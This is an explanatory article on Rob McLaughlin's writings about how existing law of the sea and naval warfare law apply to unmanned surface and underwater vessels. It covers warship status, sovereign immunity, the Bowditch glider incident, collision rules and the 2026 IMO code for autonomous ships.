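# Rob McLaughlin on unmanned naval vehicles and the law of the sea

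## McLaughlin's case for relying on existing law

Navies increasingly use vessels that sail with no one on board. These craft clear mines, gather intelligence and track submarines, and some carry weapons. The main treaty on the law of the sea dates from 1982, and its drafters had crewed ships in mind. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the existing rules can cover unmanned vessels or states need new ones. Rob McLaughlin, an Australian professor of international law and former naval officer, has written on the question since 2011. He argues that the general principles of existing law are enough for now, and that states should write detailed new rules only after they have learned from experience what problems the vessels cause.

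### Career and writings

McLaughlin served in the Royal Australian Navy for several decades, first at sea and later as a lawyer. According to Charles Sturt University's *Rob McLaughlin*, he worked in surface ships and submarines, deployed to East Timor and Iraq, and later became Director of the Naval Legal Service. From 2012 to 2014 he was the first head of the Maritime Crime Program at the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. He holds a doctorate from Cambridge and has taught at the Australian National University and UNSW Canberra. He has been a professor at the Australian National Centre for Ocean Resources and Security since June 2019, according to the University of Wollongong's *Rob McLaughlin*.

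McLaughlin's main writings on unmanned vessels begin with *Unmanned Naval Vehicles at Sea* (2011), an article on "the adequacy of the law" in the *Journal of Law, Information and Science*. In the same issue, Hagger and McCormack (2011) likewise asked, in *Regulating the use of unmanned combat vehicles*, whether the general principles of international humanitarian law are sufficient. McLaughlin's chapter *Unmanned Naval Vehicles and the Law of Naval Warfare* followed in 2014, in a book on new technologies that he edited with Hitoshi Nasu.

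He wrote most of the later work with others. *Naval robots and rescue* (Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard, 2017) deals with sailors left in the water after a battle. *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a joint article, covers commercial shipping, naval warfare and maritime security. *Maritime autonomous vehicles and drug trafficking by sea* (McLaughlin and Klein, 2021) discusses how police and smugglers use these vehicles. McLaughlin also helped edit the 2025 volume *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles and International Law* and wrote its chapter on long-range underwater vehicles that gather intelligence.

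### Vehicles, zones and bodies of law

An unmanned surface vehicle (USV) is a self-propelled craft that travels on the water with no one on board. An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) does the same below the surface. "Unmanned vessel" is a convenient term for both, but writers have not agreed on a standard one. Klein (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles within the International Law Framework to Enhance Maritime Security*, lists twelve terms and acronyms in use and then uses a different one. The craft range from small gliders that collect ocean data to the US Navy's Sea Hunter, a 132-foot trimaran designed to stay at sea for more than a month and cover thousands of kilometres.

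Some unmanned vessels are steered remotely by a person ashore or on another ship who reads the craft's sensors. Others are autonomous, with software making the decisions during the voyage. Many combine the two, and US Navy plans allow for a middle level at which the vessel performs some operations by itself and waits for an operator to start others. Sparrow and colleagues found in 2017 that most naval systems were still remotely operated, but they expected this to change. An enemy can attack the communication link. Under water the link hardly works, because large amounts of data do not travel far through the sea, and any signal may also give away the vessel's position. UUVs therefore have to act by themselves for long periods, which matters for McLaughlin's argument because it depends on being able to trace who controls a vessel.

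Several bodies of law apply to unmanned naval vehicles. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out what ships may do in each part of the ocean. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) cover lookout, steering and signals. In wartime, the law of armed conflict also governs whom and what a force may attack. Its naval branch, the law of naval warfare, gives the full right to attack and capture only to warships, which under Article 29 of UNCLOS must have a commander and a crew.

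UNCLOS divides the sea by distance from the coast. A state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles, but foreign ships may cross it in innocent passage, meaning without harming the state's peace, good order or security. Separate rules of passage apply in international straits and in the sea lanes of archipelagic states such as Indonesia. The exclusive economic zone extends out to 200 nautical miles, and the coastal state controls resources and scientific research there. The United States insists that foreign navies may carry out military activities in the zone without the coastal state's consent, but China, India, Malaysia and Pakistan disagree. The high seas lie beyond the zone and are open to all.

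McLaughlin sees these lines as useful to both sides. Foreign warships may not collect intelligence inside the 12-mile limit, which makes the coastal state more secure, but other navies also know that they may collect it at 12.1 miles. A state that seeks a new restriction on unmanned vessels may also make clear to its rivals what they remain free to do.

### General principles before detailed rules

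McLaughlin first argues that a new technology almost always arrives before the detailed rules for it. He mentions possible exceptions, such as the 1977 ENMOD Convention, which bans hostile modification of the environment, and the UNCLOS system for sharing the wealth that its drafters expected from deep seabed mining. For most inventions, the gap lasts some years. General principles fill it, because they are broad enough to cover machines that nobody had seen when states adopted them. For instance, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever the weapon. McLaughlin also considers the gap useful because it gives states time to learn how the technology behaves, so that any detailed rules they eventually write rest on practice.

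He illustrates the point with the CIA's drone strikes on Taliban commanders in Pakistan. These raise the same legal questions as if a special forces team had crossed the border and shot the commanders, though the facts that go into the answers differ. In either case, a lawyer would have to ask whether the law of armed conflict or the law on policing applied, and what status the person who fired had. A CIA controller may not be a combatant in the way that a soldier is, but that problem is older than drones. The lawyer would also ask whether the attackers had violated Pakistan's territory, by air or by land, and whether they had identified the target properly. The test for identification is the same whether they relied on a high-resolution camera or a soldier watching from a hill.

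McLaughlin applies this reasoning to the sea. He treats an unmanned vessel as a means or method of warfare under the law of armed conflict, like any other weapon or platform, and as a vessel or a system belonging to one under the law of the sea. The operator is a human being with the same duties as a commanding officer, pilot or weapons guidance officer. Klein cites the 2011 article, along with work by the American scholar James Kraska, as preferring that general principles accommodate the changing technology.

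McLaughlin thinks the law for unmanned naval vehicles is, and should be, fundamentally the same as for older weapons and ships, on two conditions. There must be a traceable path of control over the vessel and of responsibility for its use, and lawyers must recognise that errors and mistakes can happen.

McLaughlin requires a traceable path of responsibility, but prosecutors need not be able to name one person who is guilty of a crime. A fully autonomous vessel might fire at the wrong target without anyone pressing a button, yet people designed its software, entered its data, set its parameters and sent it on the mission. No court has yet divided responsibility among such people, but he sees no reason why one could not do so under present law. Commanders in particular keep their duties when they send out an autonomous weapon.

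McLaughlin bases his allowance for error on how lawyers already treat accidents in war. Bad data, a misjudgement, a system flaw or several small failures that coincide can lead to a terrible result for which nobody is criminally liable. He argues that people should judge an unmanned vessel by the same standard and not expect it to be free of mistakes.

He also accepts that general principles may become fundamentally inadequate if the line of control or responsibility becomes uncertain in law. This makes his thesis easier to test than a bare claim that existing law is enough. The line of control is clear for a remotely controlled USV, because someone is steering it at every moment. It is harder to establish for a UUV that has been out of contact for weeks, because it runs back to the people who programmed and launched the vessel and is only as clear as the records of their instructions.

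### The ban on expanding bullets

McLaughlin thinks that new rules can wait and that making them early can do harm. Negotiators may agree on something weaker than the principle they set out to improve, or they may disagree so openly that opportunists exploit the uncertainty. A ban can also remain in force after the facts behind it have changed, which he illustrates with the history of small arms.

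In 1899 states agreed to prohibit bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. They were reacting to the effects of a British round, the Mk IV dum-dum, but they defined the prohibited bullet by its technical features rather than by the harm it did. Over the following century manufacturers refined expanding rounds and the means of delivering them accurately. Many police services now prefer these rounds because they stop a person faster than many standard military bullets and tend to stay in the body, whereas a standard bullet can pass through and hit a bystander. Soldiers still may not use them against an enemy, even where they would stop the fighter and reduce the risk to civilians.

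McLaughlin suggests that states might have done better to keep applying the principle against causing unnecessary suffering to combatants, which would have let them judge each new bullet by its effects. He fears the same mistake with unmanned combat vehicles. A restriction based on the civilian casualties that today's models cause could remain in force after later models had become more accurate than crewed weapons. He already sees an advantage in aerial drones, which can watch a target for much longer than a pilot and wait for a moment when fewer civilians are near.

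The bullet example is a good argument against prohibitions on particular designs. It is a weaker argument against a rule that describes an effect, since better technology could satisfy it. It is weaker still against a rule that prohibits nothing and only settles whether an unmanned vessel counts as a ship, or who may seize it. Many of the open questions about unmanned vessels are questions like these.

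McLaughlin calls it indefensible to claim that the law is complete, because nobody can know what inventions will come or how public opinion will change, and he expects that states will eventually need more detailed rules. But he rejects the idea that there is a legal vacuum they must fill at once. His view seems to have changed little in later years. One of the three approaches to regulation that McLaughlin (2021) listed in a set of slides on autonomous weapons was that existing law can manage through general principles, interpretation and analogy. A frontier would come at some point, probably with advanced machine learning, "but we are not there yet".

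### The case against waiting

Matt Bartlett, writing in a New Zealand law review, reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same legal materials. *Game of Drones* (Bartlett, 2018) starts with an incident in December 2016, when Chinese forces seized a small ocean glider deployed by the US Navy ship *Bowditch* in the South China Sea. The United States said that the glider had sovereign immunity, which protects a state's vessels from seizure. China offered little legal basis for the seizure beyond the ambiguity of the law, and returned the glider after five days of talks. Bartlett considers such ambiguity "unacceptably dangerous" in waters where rival navies already disagree about their rights, and proposes a new convention or a less formal code of conduct.

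His main legal objection concerns the word "vessel". Nearly all the important provisions of UNCLOS apply to ships or vessels, which the treaty doesn't define, and Bartlett finds respectable arguments on both sides of whether unmanned craft qualify. This weakens the comparison between a drone and a special forces team. The targeting rules in the law of armed conflict apply to whoever attacks, with whatever weapon, but many rights in the law of the sea depend on what kind of craft is involved. Someone therefore has to classify the craft before applying any principle. McLaughlin would answer that lawyers can do this by interpretation. He may well be right, but two governments in a dispute can interpret the word differently, as the *Bowditch* incident suggests.

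Waiting also has consequences, because part of the law of the sea is custom, which grows out of what states do and accept as law. Bartlett reports an argument by the scholars Michael Schmitt and David Goddard that unmanned craft may count as vessels through custom, whatever the text of UNCLOS means. If so, the navies that deploy such craft first will do most to shape the rules, and countries without them will have little say. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, a study of how states define these craft, concentrates on Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States because they already have such systems in their fleets and may influence how the legal questions are settled.

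Delay may also make a treaty harder to reach. American funding for unmanned maritime technology rose from $524 million in the 2017 financial year to $982 million in 2019, and Bartlett expects states to resist limits on anything they have come to regard as vital. This is a problem for McLaughlin's plan to learn first and legislate later, since states may no longer want the rules by the time they have the experience. But it is also a problem for Bartlett's proposal, because the powers whose agreement he needs had already invested heavily when he wrote.

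Klein's view is closer to McLaughlin's. She would first ask where an activity is happening and what it is, and would ask whether the craft is a ship only when the answer affects someone's rights or duties. She finds that, on this approach, unmanned vessels largely fit within the existing framework, though they do not fix its existing shortcomings. Baker (2025) has since asked how far the use of such vehicles for covert or harmful acts short of war challenges the present law at sea.

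McLaughlin has not always recommended patience. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 obliges warring parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for the shipwrecked and wounded. This is the kind of general principle he relies on, but Sparrow and colleagues, including McLaughlin, pointed out that if the only vessels near enough to help are unmanned and have no rescue equipment, there may be no possible measures to take. They wanted the international community to move quickly, before the designs are fixed, to establish an expectation that navies will build some rescue capacity into these vessels.

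## Whether an unmanned vessel can be a warship, and what immunity it has

UNCLOS gives sovereign immunity to warships and to government ships on non-commercial service. A navy that claims immunity for an unmanned vessel has to show that the vessel belongs to one of these classes, or find another legal ground for protecting it. In his 2014 chapter, McLaughlin concluded that an unmanned vessel controlled from shore is not strictly a warship but has the same immunity. He later co-authored two works that take a wider view of what can be a warship.

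### Ships and other craft

Both classes consist of ships, a term UNCLOS does not define. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, thought the treaty appears to assume a crew. Article 94, for example, requires a flag state to put each ship in the charge of a qualified master and officers, with a crew suited to its size and equipment. They also saw an argument for counting uncrewed craft as ships. UNCLOS aims at a comprehensive legal order for the sea, and leaving out large ocean-going craft merely because nobody was on board would create an odd gap. But some states may prefer to exclude uncrewed craft, since ships have rights of passage close to foreign coasts. Schmitt and Goddard thought it too early for a definite answer and expected state practice to be important in providing one.

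Other treaties do define the term, each for its own purpose. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships covers vessels of any type, including submersibles and fixed platforms, because it is meant to limit pollution as far as possible. The COLREGs cover craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". Schmitt and Goddard read this as excluding unmanned craft that cannot carry goods or people. McLaughlin disagrees because he thinks a vessel need not carry anything separate from itself, and a USV transports its own sensors and weapons.

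There is no common definition, so an unmanned craft's status depends largely on its flag state. According to an article from CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, that state decides, provided the craft meets the minimum requirements of UNCLOS. Global ECCO found that several governments already treat unmanned craft as ships or vessels. The United Kingdom registered 23 of them as vessels in 2021. Australia's maritime safety regulator applies the same framework to them as to other vessels, and a Canadian federal court decided in 2002, in a case about a submersible, that a vessel does not need a crew on board. New Zealand lets owners register unmanned ships but expects them to apply for exemptions from the rules on crewing and watchkeeping.

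Much of this evidence comes from civil regulators, who deal with registration and safety and have no reason to consider immunity. Global ECCO concluded that practice is not yet uniform enough for unmanned craft to count as vessels under customary law.

Ship status also brings duties. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy pointed out in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles* that unmanned craft that count as ships must comply with existing shipping rules, and that this becomes harder as the craft become more autonomous. A navy that calls a small glider a ship to protect it therefore takes on obligations written for ships with crews.

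### The definition in Article 29

If an unmanned vessel is a ship, it must also meet the definition in Article 29 to be a warship. That definition goes back to Hague Convention VII of 1907, which dealt with merchant ships that navies converted for war. A converted ship had to bear the marks of its country's warships, have a commissioned officer listed in the fighting fleet as its commander, have a crew under military discipline, and observe the laws of war. The state also had to announce the conversion in its list of warships. Article 29 keeps the requirements on marks, command and crew, and adds that the ship must belong to the armed forces.

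The older concern behind these rules was privateering, in which governments authorised private shipowners to attack and capture enemy vessels. The Paris Declaration prohibited it in 1856. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, recalls in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* that privateers regularly employed criminals. A commissioned officer and a disciplined crew distinguished a state's warship from an armed private vessel.

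McLaughlin sees no difficulty with ownership, since an unmanned vessel can plainly belong to a navy. Markings are also easy to add, and the CIMSEC article suggests that a USV might fly a naval ensign. The command requirement is harder to meet. One could stretch "under the command of" to include an officer at a distant console, but McLaughlin doubts that the definition of a warship allows this, because it also requires a ship "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

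McLaughlin finds it hard to see how people ashore can man a ship in any practical sense. He also questions the argument, which a government might make, that the vessel includes the control station and the controller on land as well as the hull at sea. Three years later, Schmitt and Goddard also concluded that, on the plain text, unmanned vessels cannot be warships even if they are ships. They added that the criteria may soften in time.

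### Immunity through a parent ship or government service

McLaughlin makes an exception for a USV or UUV that a warship launches and controls. He regards such a craft as one of the warship's systems, whose status comes partly from the ship, and compares it to a ship's helicopter. A warship using an archipelagic sea lane must keep moving without delay. So must a maritime patrol aircraft overhead, because it is making the passage in its own right. But a warship's helicopter may fly ahead to identify a distant radar contact and then return to the ship, because it is acting as a sensor of the warship, which is the unit making the passage.

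He finds support in the German Navy's handbook for commanders, which treats drones under a warship's control as sharing its legal status and immunity. The American handbook in force at the time seemed to contradict this. It described USVs and UUVs on exclusively government, non-commercial service as immune, and added that their "status is not dependent on the status of its launch platform". But this sentence appears in a section on "other naval craft", not warships, and McLaughlin thinks it deals with a government UUV operating from a commercial ship. On his reading, such a UUV keeps its own immunity rather than taking the lower status of the ship that launched it.

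This makes the two handbooks compatible, but the American sentence has no such limit. Schmitt and Goddard thought the United States was going further than Germany, because the word "craft" suggested to them that the country was relying on the immunity of state property in general, which does not require a device to be a ship.

An unmanned vessel controlled from shore has no parent ship whose status it could share. McLaughlin does not think it is strictly a warship, but he sees no need to broaden the definition of a warship to include it, because the vessel can be a government ship on non-commercial service. UNCLOS gives these ships the same immunity as warships and, because it does not define the class, does not require them to have a commander or crew.

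In peacetime this makes little difference to a navy. Schmitt and Goddard found that government ships with clear markings and proper authority may seize pirates, board suspect vessels and carry out hot pursuit, as warships may. The only UNCLOS provision on immunity they found that mentions warships alone is Article 30, which lets a coastal state order a warship that ignores its laws to leave the territorial sea. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* contrasts this with the "necessary steps" that a coastal state may take against other ships whose passage is not innocent. Schmitt and Goddard doubted that the contrast matters for government ships, which already have broad immunity. Warship status matters in wartime, because only warships may exercise belligerent rights.

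The weak point in McLaughlin's solution is its assumption that an unmanned vessel is a ship. He avoids the crew requirement for warships by classing the vessel as a government ship, a category that has no crew requirement but still covers only ships. He regarded the assumption as unproblematic in 2014, and it is fair for a large vessel like the Sea Hunter but doubtful for a glider that one or two people can lift.

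### The 2020 article on command and crew

In their joint 2020 article, McLaughlin, Natalie Klein, Douglas Guilfoyle and Md Saiful Karim argue that the command and crew requirements in Article 29 are about responsibility more than physical presence. On that reading, an officer can command a vessel from ashore, and its operators can be its crew wherever they are, as long as they are under military discipline. A shore-controlled vessel could then be a warship, which McLaughlin had denied in his own chapter.

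McLaughlin wrote the 2020 article with three others, so it does not prove that he changed his mind. He may have been persuaded, or he may have accepted a position his colleagues preferred. But the newer reading fits his general approach somewhat better than the older one. He relies on existing law only where there is a traceable path of control and responsibility, and the 2020 article in effect looks for the same thing in Article 29.

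The history of privateering also helps the case that an unmanned vessel can be a warship. Heintschel von Heinegg argues that the texts of 1856, 1907 and 1982 all emphasise military discipline rather than manning, so a warship does not need people on board. But the definition still includes the word "manned". If the drafters had cared only about discipline, they could have required it of whoever operated the ship and left the word out.

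If responsibility is the test, who operates the vessel matters a great deal. In *The Warship's Remote Operator*, Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024) describe US Navy trials, some involving civilian crews, in which operators controlled unmanned vessels from the shore and from another ship. A vessel whose operators are civilians outside military discipline would fail Article 29 even on the more generous reading, and would resemble the private ships that the 1907 rules were meant to exclude. According to The Strategist, it is at least arguable that a remotely controlled vehicle fits the definition, but full autonomy raises problems with both command and crew.

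### The *Bowditch* glider

The best-known test of the immunity argument is China's seizure of a glider, a UUV that the US ship *Bowditch* was operating about 50 nautical miles off the Philippine coast. The US Department of Defense said the glider had been collecting data on salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound, and called it a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States".

The *Bowditch* is a survey ship and not a warship, so the glider could not have taken a warship's status from it. Under the reasoning in McLaughlin's chapter, the glider would still be protected as a government ship. His idea of reflected status might protect it too, if that idea extends from warships to other immune ships.

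In the 2020 article, McLaughlin and his co-authors doubted both arguments. They found the case for calling the glider a ship "not compelling", and they questioned whether a parent ship's immunity can extend to a vehicle hundreds of miles away. These doubts are as important a departure from the chapter as the new reading of Article 29. That reading makes it easier for a large unmanned vessel to be a warship, while the doubts make it harder for a small device to have any immunity under UNCLOS.

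Distance also limits the comparison with a helicopter. A helicopter is back on deck within hours, and the ship's officers direct it throughout. Some gliders can stay at sea for a year or more, by which time the ship that launched them may be in another ocean. Calling such a glider part of the ship's equipment is artificial. Its operators may well be ashore by then, but in that case McLaughlin would have to treat it as an independent government ship, and it is doubtful whether it is a ship at all.

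The immunity of state property avoids this difficulty. Schmitt and Goddard described the principle as well established, if poorly understood, and thought it applied at sea because key provisions of UNCLOS are subject to other rules of international law. They therefore considered the American position sound for any device that the state owns and uses only for non-commercial purposes. This is probably the strongest argument for the glider's immunity, and it leads to the result McLaughlin wanted. But it protects less than ship status would, because immunity from seizure does not give a device a ship's rights of passage. The United States seemed to want those rights too. Schmitt and Goddard thought it was moving towards claiming clearly that unmanned craft are ships, and expected the next edition of its handbook to call them "vessels", as the Pentagon had done in its protest.

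China's return of the glider did not change the law, and later incidents have not clarified it much. The Strategist reports that the United States has claimed immunity against Iran too, while China appears to have kept silent after Indonesia seized a glider. Silence is weak evidence of a legal opinion, because a government may have accepted that its device had no immunity or may not have wanted to admit owning it.

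### Later handbooks and expert manuals

The United States has since divided unmanned craft into ships and other systems. Under the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, issued jointly by the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022), properly flagged unmanned ships have their own rights of passage. During its passage, a larger vessel may deploy unmanned systems that are not ships if their use complies with the rules for that passage.

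The American test is close to McLaughlin's distinction between an independent vessel and a system of its parent ship, but it depends on how the craft is classified rather than, as in his, on where control comes from. Global ECCO adds that US Navy policy recognises the immunity of state-owned ships on non-commercial service, and infers that unmanned craft on such service are also immune.

On warship status, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), by Kraska, Pedrozo and colleagues, goes well beyond McLaughlin's chapter. It recognises every state's right to designate an unmanned vessel as a warship. McLaughlin was one of its nine authors, as was Heintschel von Heinegg. Like the 2020 article, this joint text accepts a position that McLaughlin had rejected when writing alone.

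The manual is meant to restate existing law, but its rule on unmanned warships reflects the view of one group of specialists, and others who know the subject equally well have resisted it. The manual grew out of an attempt to update the *San Remo Manual* of 1994, the standard expert text on war at sea. Heintschel von Heinegg recounts that some experts left that project because they disliked its slow pace and the limits on changing its rules, and then wrote the Newport text. At an online meeting before the split, members of the San Remo group had voiced considerable opposition to counting certain unmanned systems as warships.

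Four of the nine authors edited a second edition. James Kraska, who helped write the first, summarises the changes in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). Under the new text, a vessel operating independently of human decisions may still have a commanding officer and a crew, who may serve on another ship or ashore. This keeps the words of Article 29 but stretches their meaning, because if software makes every decision during a voyage, the crew may consist of people who launched the vessel and are waiting for it to report. However, the editors class the remotely controlled explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine expend in attacks as weapons, not warships.

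Kraska wrote the chapter on immunity in the 2025 volume *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles and International Law*. McLaughlin's own chapter discusses long-range vehicles, for which distance from a parent ship matters most. *Command, Crew, and Code* (Foley, 2026) defends sovereign immunity for autonomous warships under UNCLOS.

Commodore Ian Park, the Royal Navy's head of legal services, also starts with whether the craft is a ship. In slides for a 2026 talk, *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment*, he links ship status to the capacity to be a warship, to immunity and to navigational rights. The slides are not a formal statement of British policy, but they suggest that he does not think a vessel needs people on board to be a warship. Park also distinguishes "unmanned" craft, which have no humans on board, from "uncrewed" craft, which may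 carry passengers or specialists who are not crew. A USV could therefore have people on board and still depend on operators elsewhere to meet the crew requirement in Article 29.

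## Collision rules, rights of passage and submerged vehicles

A navy has to settle how its USV will avoid other traffic before the craft leaves harbour, although in peacetime it can leave open whether the craft is a warship. McLaughlin discussed the collision rules briefly in his 2014 chapter and thought that existing law and the sensors on a modern craft cover the problem well enough. He then used the example of a submerged UUV to argue that confrontations under the existing rules may be less dangerous when nobody is on board.

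### Which craft must follow the COLREGs

The COLREGs apply to "all vessels upon the high seas" and in connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate, so naval craft must follow them too. McLaughlin counts a USV as a vessel if it can make way, which means moving through the water under power. A vessel is "underway" whenever it is not aground, at anchor or tied to the shore, even if it is not making way. A USV can turn and slow down as the rules require, unlike a floating log or a fixed platform, which cannot make way. McLaughlin adds that the definition is broad for a good reason, because sailors can predict the movements of other craft better when more of them follow the same rules.

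This reading suits the purpose of the COLREGs, but it does not settle what a vessel is in other areas of law. Veal and colleagues point out that a craft need not carry people or goods to be a ship under English law, while the US Supreme Court asks whether a reasonable observer would think the craft was designed to carry them. Some small USVs would probably fail the American test but, on McLaughlin's reading, would still have to follow the COLREGs.

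McLaughlin also explains that a vessel is "not under command" when some special circumstance, such as an engine failure, leaves it unable to manoeuvre, not simply when nobody is on board. Other ships must keep out of the way of a vessel not under command, so the mistaken reading would give every USV priority over ordinary traffic. "Command" here means that the vessel responds to orders to turn or change speed, and those orders can come over a remote link if the link is good enough for normal collision avoidance. A remotely controlled USV that lost its link would therefore be "not under command" unless its software could still avoid other ships.

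### The duty to keep a lookout

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" to fully assess the risk of collision. McLaughlin sees little difference between a bridge officer in fog who is absorbed in the radar and a remote controller who sees the same radar picture on a screen ashore. If the radar fails, the officer has to peer into the fog and listen for other ships' signals. McLaughlin sees no reason why a controller who receives the same or better information from the craft's sensors could not navigate just as safely.

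The comparison assumes that the picture reaches the controller instantly. Veal and colleagues describe a delay of perhaps a few seconds before the operator receives a reading, and a similar delay before the craft acts on a command. If each delay lasts three seconds, a USV at 40 knots travels about 120 metres between taking a reading and responding to it, even if the controller decides instantly. This could be serious in a crowded strait, though it matters little in the open ocean.

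The Royal Navy has adopted a policy much like McLaughlin's argument. In the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Commander Caroline Tuckett, the navy's lead legal adviser on international law, described a "principle of equivalence". Before the navy certifies an uncrewed vessel, the software must be shown to be as able as a human watchkeeper on the bridge. Park similarly says in his 2026 slides that the vessel's total awareness of its surroundings, however obtained, must equal or exceed that of a crewed vessel of the same size and purpose.

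So at least one major navy thinks it can apply Rule 5 without amending it. But Tuckett called equivalence a practical policy solution in the absence of definitive regulation. That policy would not bind a foreign court deciding who was to blame for a collision, and the court might still hold that "sight and hearing" means human sight and hearing.

McLaughlin's other argument is that a fast vessel can collide with slower traffic only within a narrow arc on either side of its bow, and he expects most USVs to travel faster than many crewed ships. The lookout must still cover every direction but can concentrate on that arc.

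He gives no figures, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that both vessels keep a constant course and speed. They will collide only if the bearing from one to the other stays the same while the distance shrinks, which means that both must be moving sideways across the line between them at the same rate. If the other ship lies at an angle θ from the USV's bow, the USV's sideways speed is its own speed multiplied by sin θ. The other ship's sideways speed cannot be greater than its total speed. The largest angle at which a slower ship can be on a collision course is therefore:

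θ = arcsin(other ship's speed / USV's speed)

A slower ship behind the USV cannot catch up, so only the arc ahead matters. The table applies the formula to traffic moving at 15 knots. It also shows how long the USV would take to meet a ship coming straight towards it from two nautical miles away.

| USV's speed | Arc on each side of the bow | Time to meet a ship two miles ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 40 knots | about 22 degrees | 2.2 minutes |
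| 27 knots | about 34 degrees | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 knots | about 49 degrees | 3.4 minutes |
| 10 knots | no limit | 4.8 minutes |

Speed does have this effect, but it also leaves less time to react. The arc also depends on the other ship's speed. For the 40-knot craft, it widens to about 39 degrees if the other vessel is a container ship doing 25 knots. McLaughlin concedes that the advantage will shrink as more vessels become faster.

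The argument does not help a USV that is slower than the surrounding traffic, because ships can approach it on a collision course from any direction, including directly behind. Many unmanned vessels are slow, since navies often want them for endurance. Even the Sea Hunter, which can reach 27 knots according to *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles*, would lose this benefit if it patrolled at 10. Under the COLREGs, an overtaking ship has to keep clear, but the slower vessel must still watch for ships that fail to do so. For slow USVs, McLaughlin's case therefore depends entirely on the quality of their sensors and of whoever or whatever interprets the data.

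Full autonomy complicates this because software then judges the risk of collision as well as gathering the information. McLaughlin admits that it could go very badly wrong, but he also expects it to remove some of the human errors that cause collisions. He thinks avoiding a ship is much easier to automate than deciding whether it is a lawful target.

### The new code for autonomous ships

Governments have started to write more detailed rules for merchant ships. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships that can operate remotely or autonomously. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the code takes effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary for now, and mostly sets goals for designers and operators instead of prescribing particular equipment.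 The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when ashore.

Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, each ship should have a certificate and a record of how it will operate, including which remote centres may control it. The operator must define the limits within which the ship can work and a fallback state for when it can no longer stay within them. The code also requires human oversight. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, wrote that this seems to contradict the code's definition of autonomous functions as ones that run without human intervention, and questioned whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. McLaughlin would probably welcome the oversight requirement, since he wants a traceable line of control.

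The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), although the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships where practicable. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so whichever of these classes an unmanned naval vessel belongs to, its operators must follow the COLREGs without any international code on how to do so.

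Navies may still copy civilian standards. Tuckett told the Lords committee that British defence vessels are exempt from the Merchant Shipping Act, but ministerial policy is to match civilian safety rules wherever practicable. The British defence regulator also has its own guidance, the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems*, and its definition of defence shipping includes warships.

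The IMO now plans an "experience-building phase" in which governments report how the voluntary code works, with talks on its framework due in December 2026. It aims to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, several delegations found that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.

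This is close to the order McLaughlin recommended, in which binding detail comes only after practical experience. But the IMO did not agree that existing rules are enough in the meantime. In its resolution adopting the code, the committee recognised that IMO instruments "currently do not adequately or fully address" the safe operation of these ships. This concerns merchant shipping, though a collision with a naval USV would be just as dangerous.

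### Sea lanes and innocent passage

McLaughlin bases his comparison with a warship's helicopter on Article 53 of UNCLOS, which requires "continuous, expeditious and unobstructed transit" through archipelagic sea lanes and so rules out loitering or patrolling. By his reasoning, a USV that a frigate launches and controls could leave the frigate's track to identify a distant ship and then return, but an identical USV controlled from shore would have to keep moving like any other vessel.

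Veal and colleagues question whether a craft's category should depend on its launching platform, since navies can launch the same UUV from various ships or from land. McLaughlin can answer that control matters more than the place of launch. He also acknowledges a limit to his helicopter analogy. The helicopter may fly ahead in the interests of the warship's safe and expeditious navigation, but that purpose would not justify sending a UUV to survey the seabed.

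The comparison does not apply to innocent passage through a territorial sea. Article 19(2)(f) lists the launching, landing or taking on board of "any military device" among the activities that make passage non-innocent. According to Veal and colleagues, this seems to cover unmanned craft that military ships deploy. A warship in innocent passage would then have to keep its USVs and UUVs on board, even if it could use them to scout ahead in a sea lane.

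An unmanned vessel may also make an innocent passage by itself, but Article 17 gives that right to "ships". This is one reason the Royal Navy registers its uncrewed craft as government vessels on non-commercial service. Tuckett said registration entitles them to passage rights and immunity, and shows other states who is accountable for them. The navy has even registered a small orange survey craft that, in her words, "looks nothing like a ship". It considers this the more cautious approach because the craft can navigate.

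Friedman suggests that an autonomous ship's passage could become non-innocent if the ship unintentionally gathers information about a coastal state. Article 19(2)(c) prohibits acts "aimed at" collecting information that harms the coastal state's security, so accidental recording should not breach it. But passage must also meet the general test of harmlessness in Article 19(1), and a government could argue that a naval USV's recordings make its passage fail that test, whatever their purpose.

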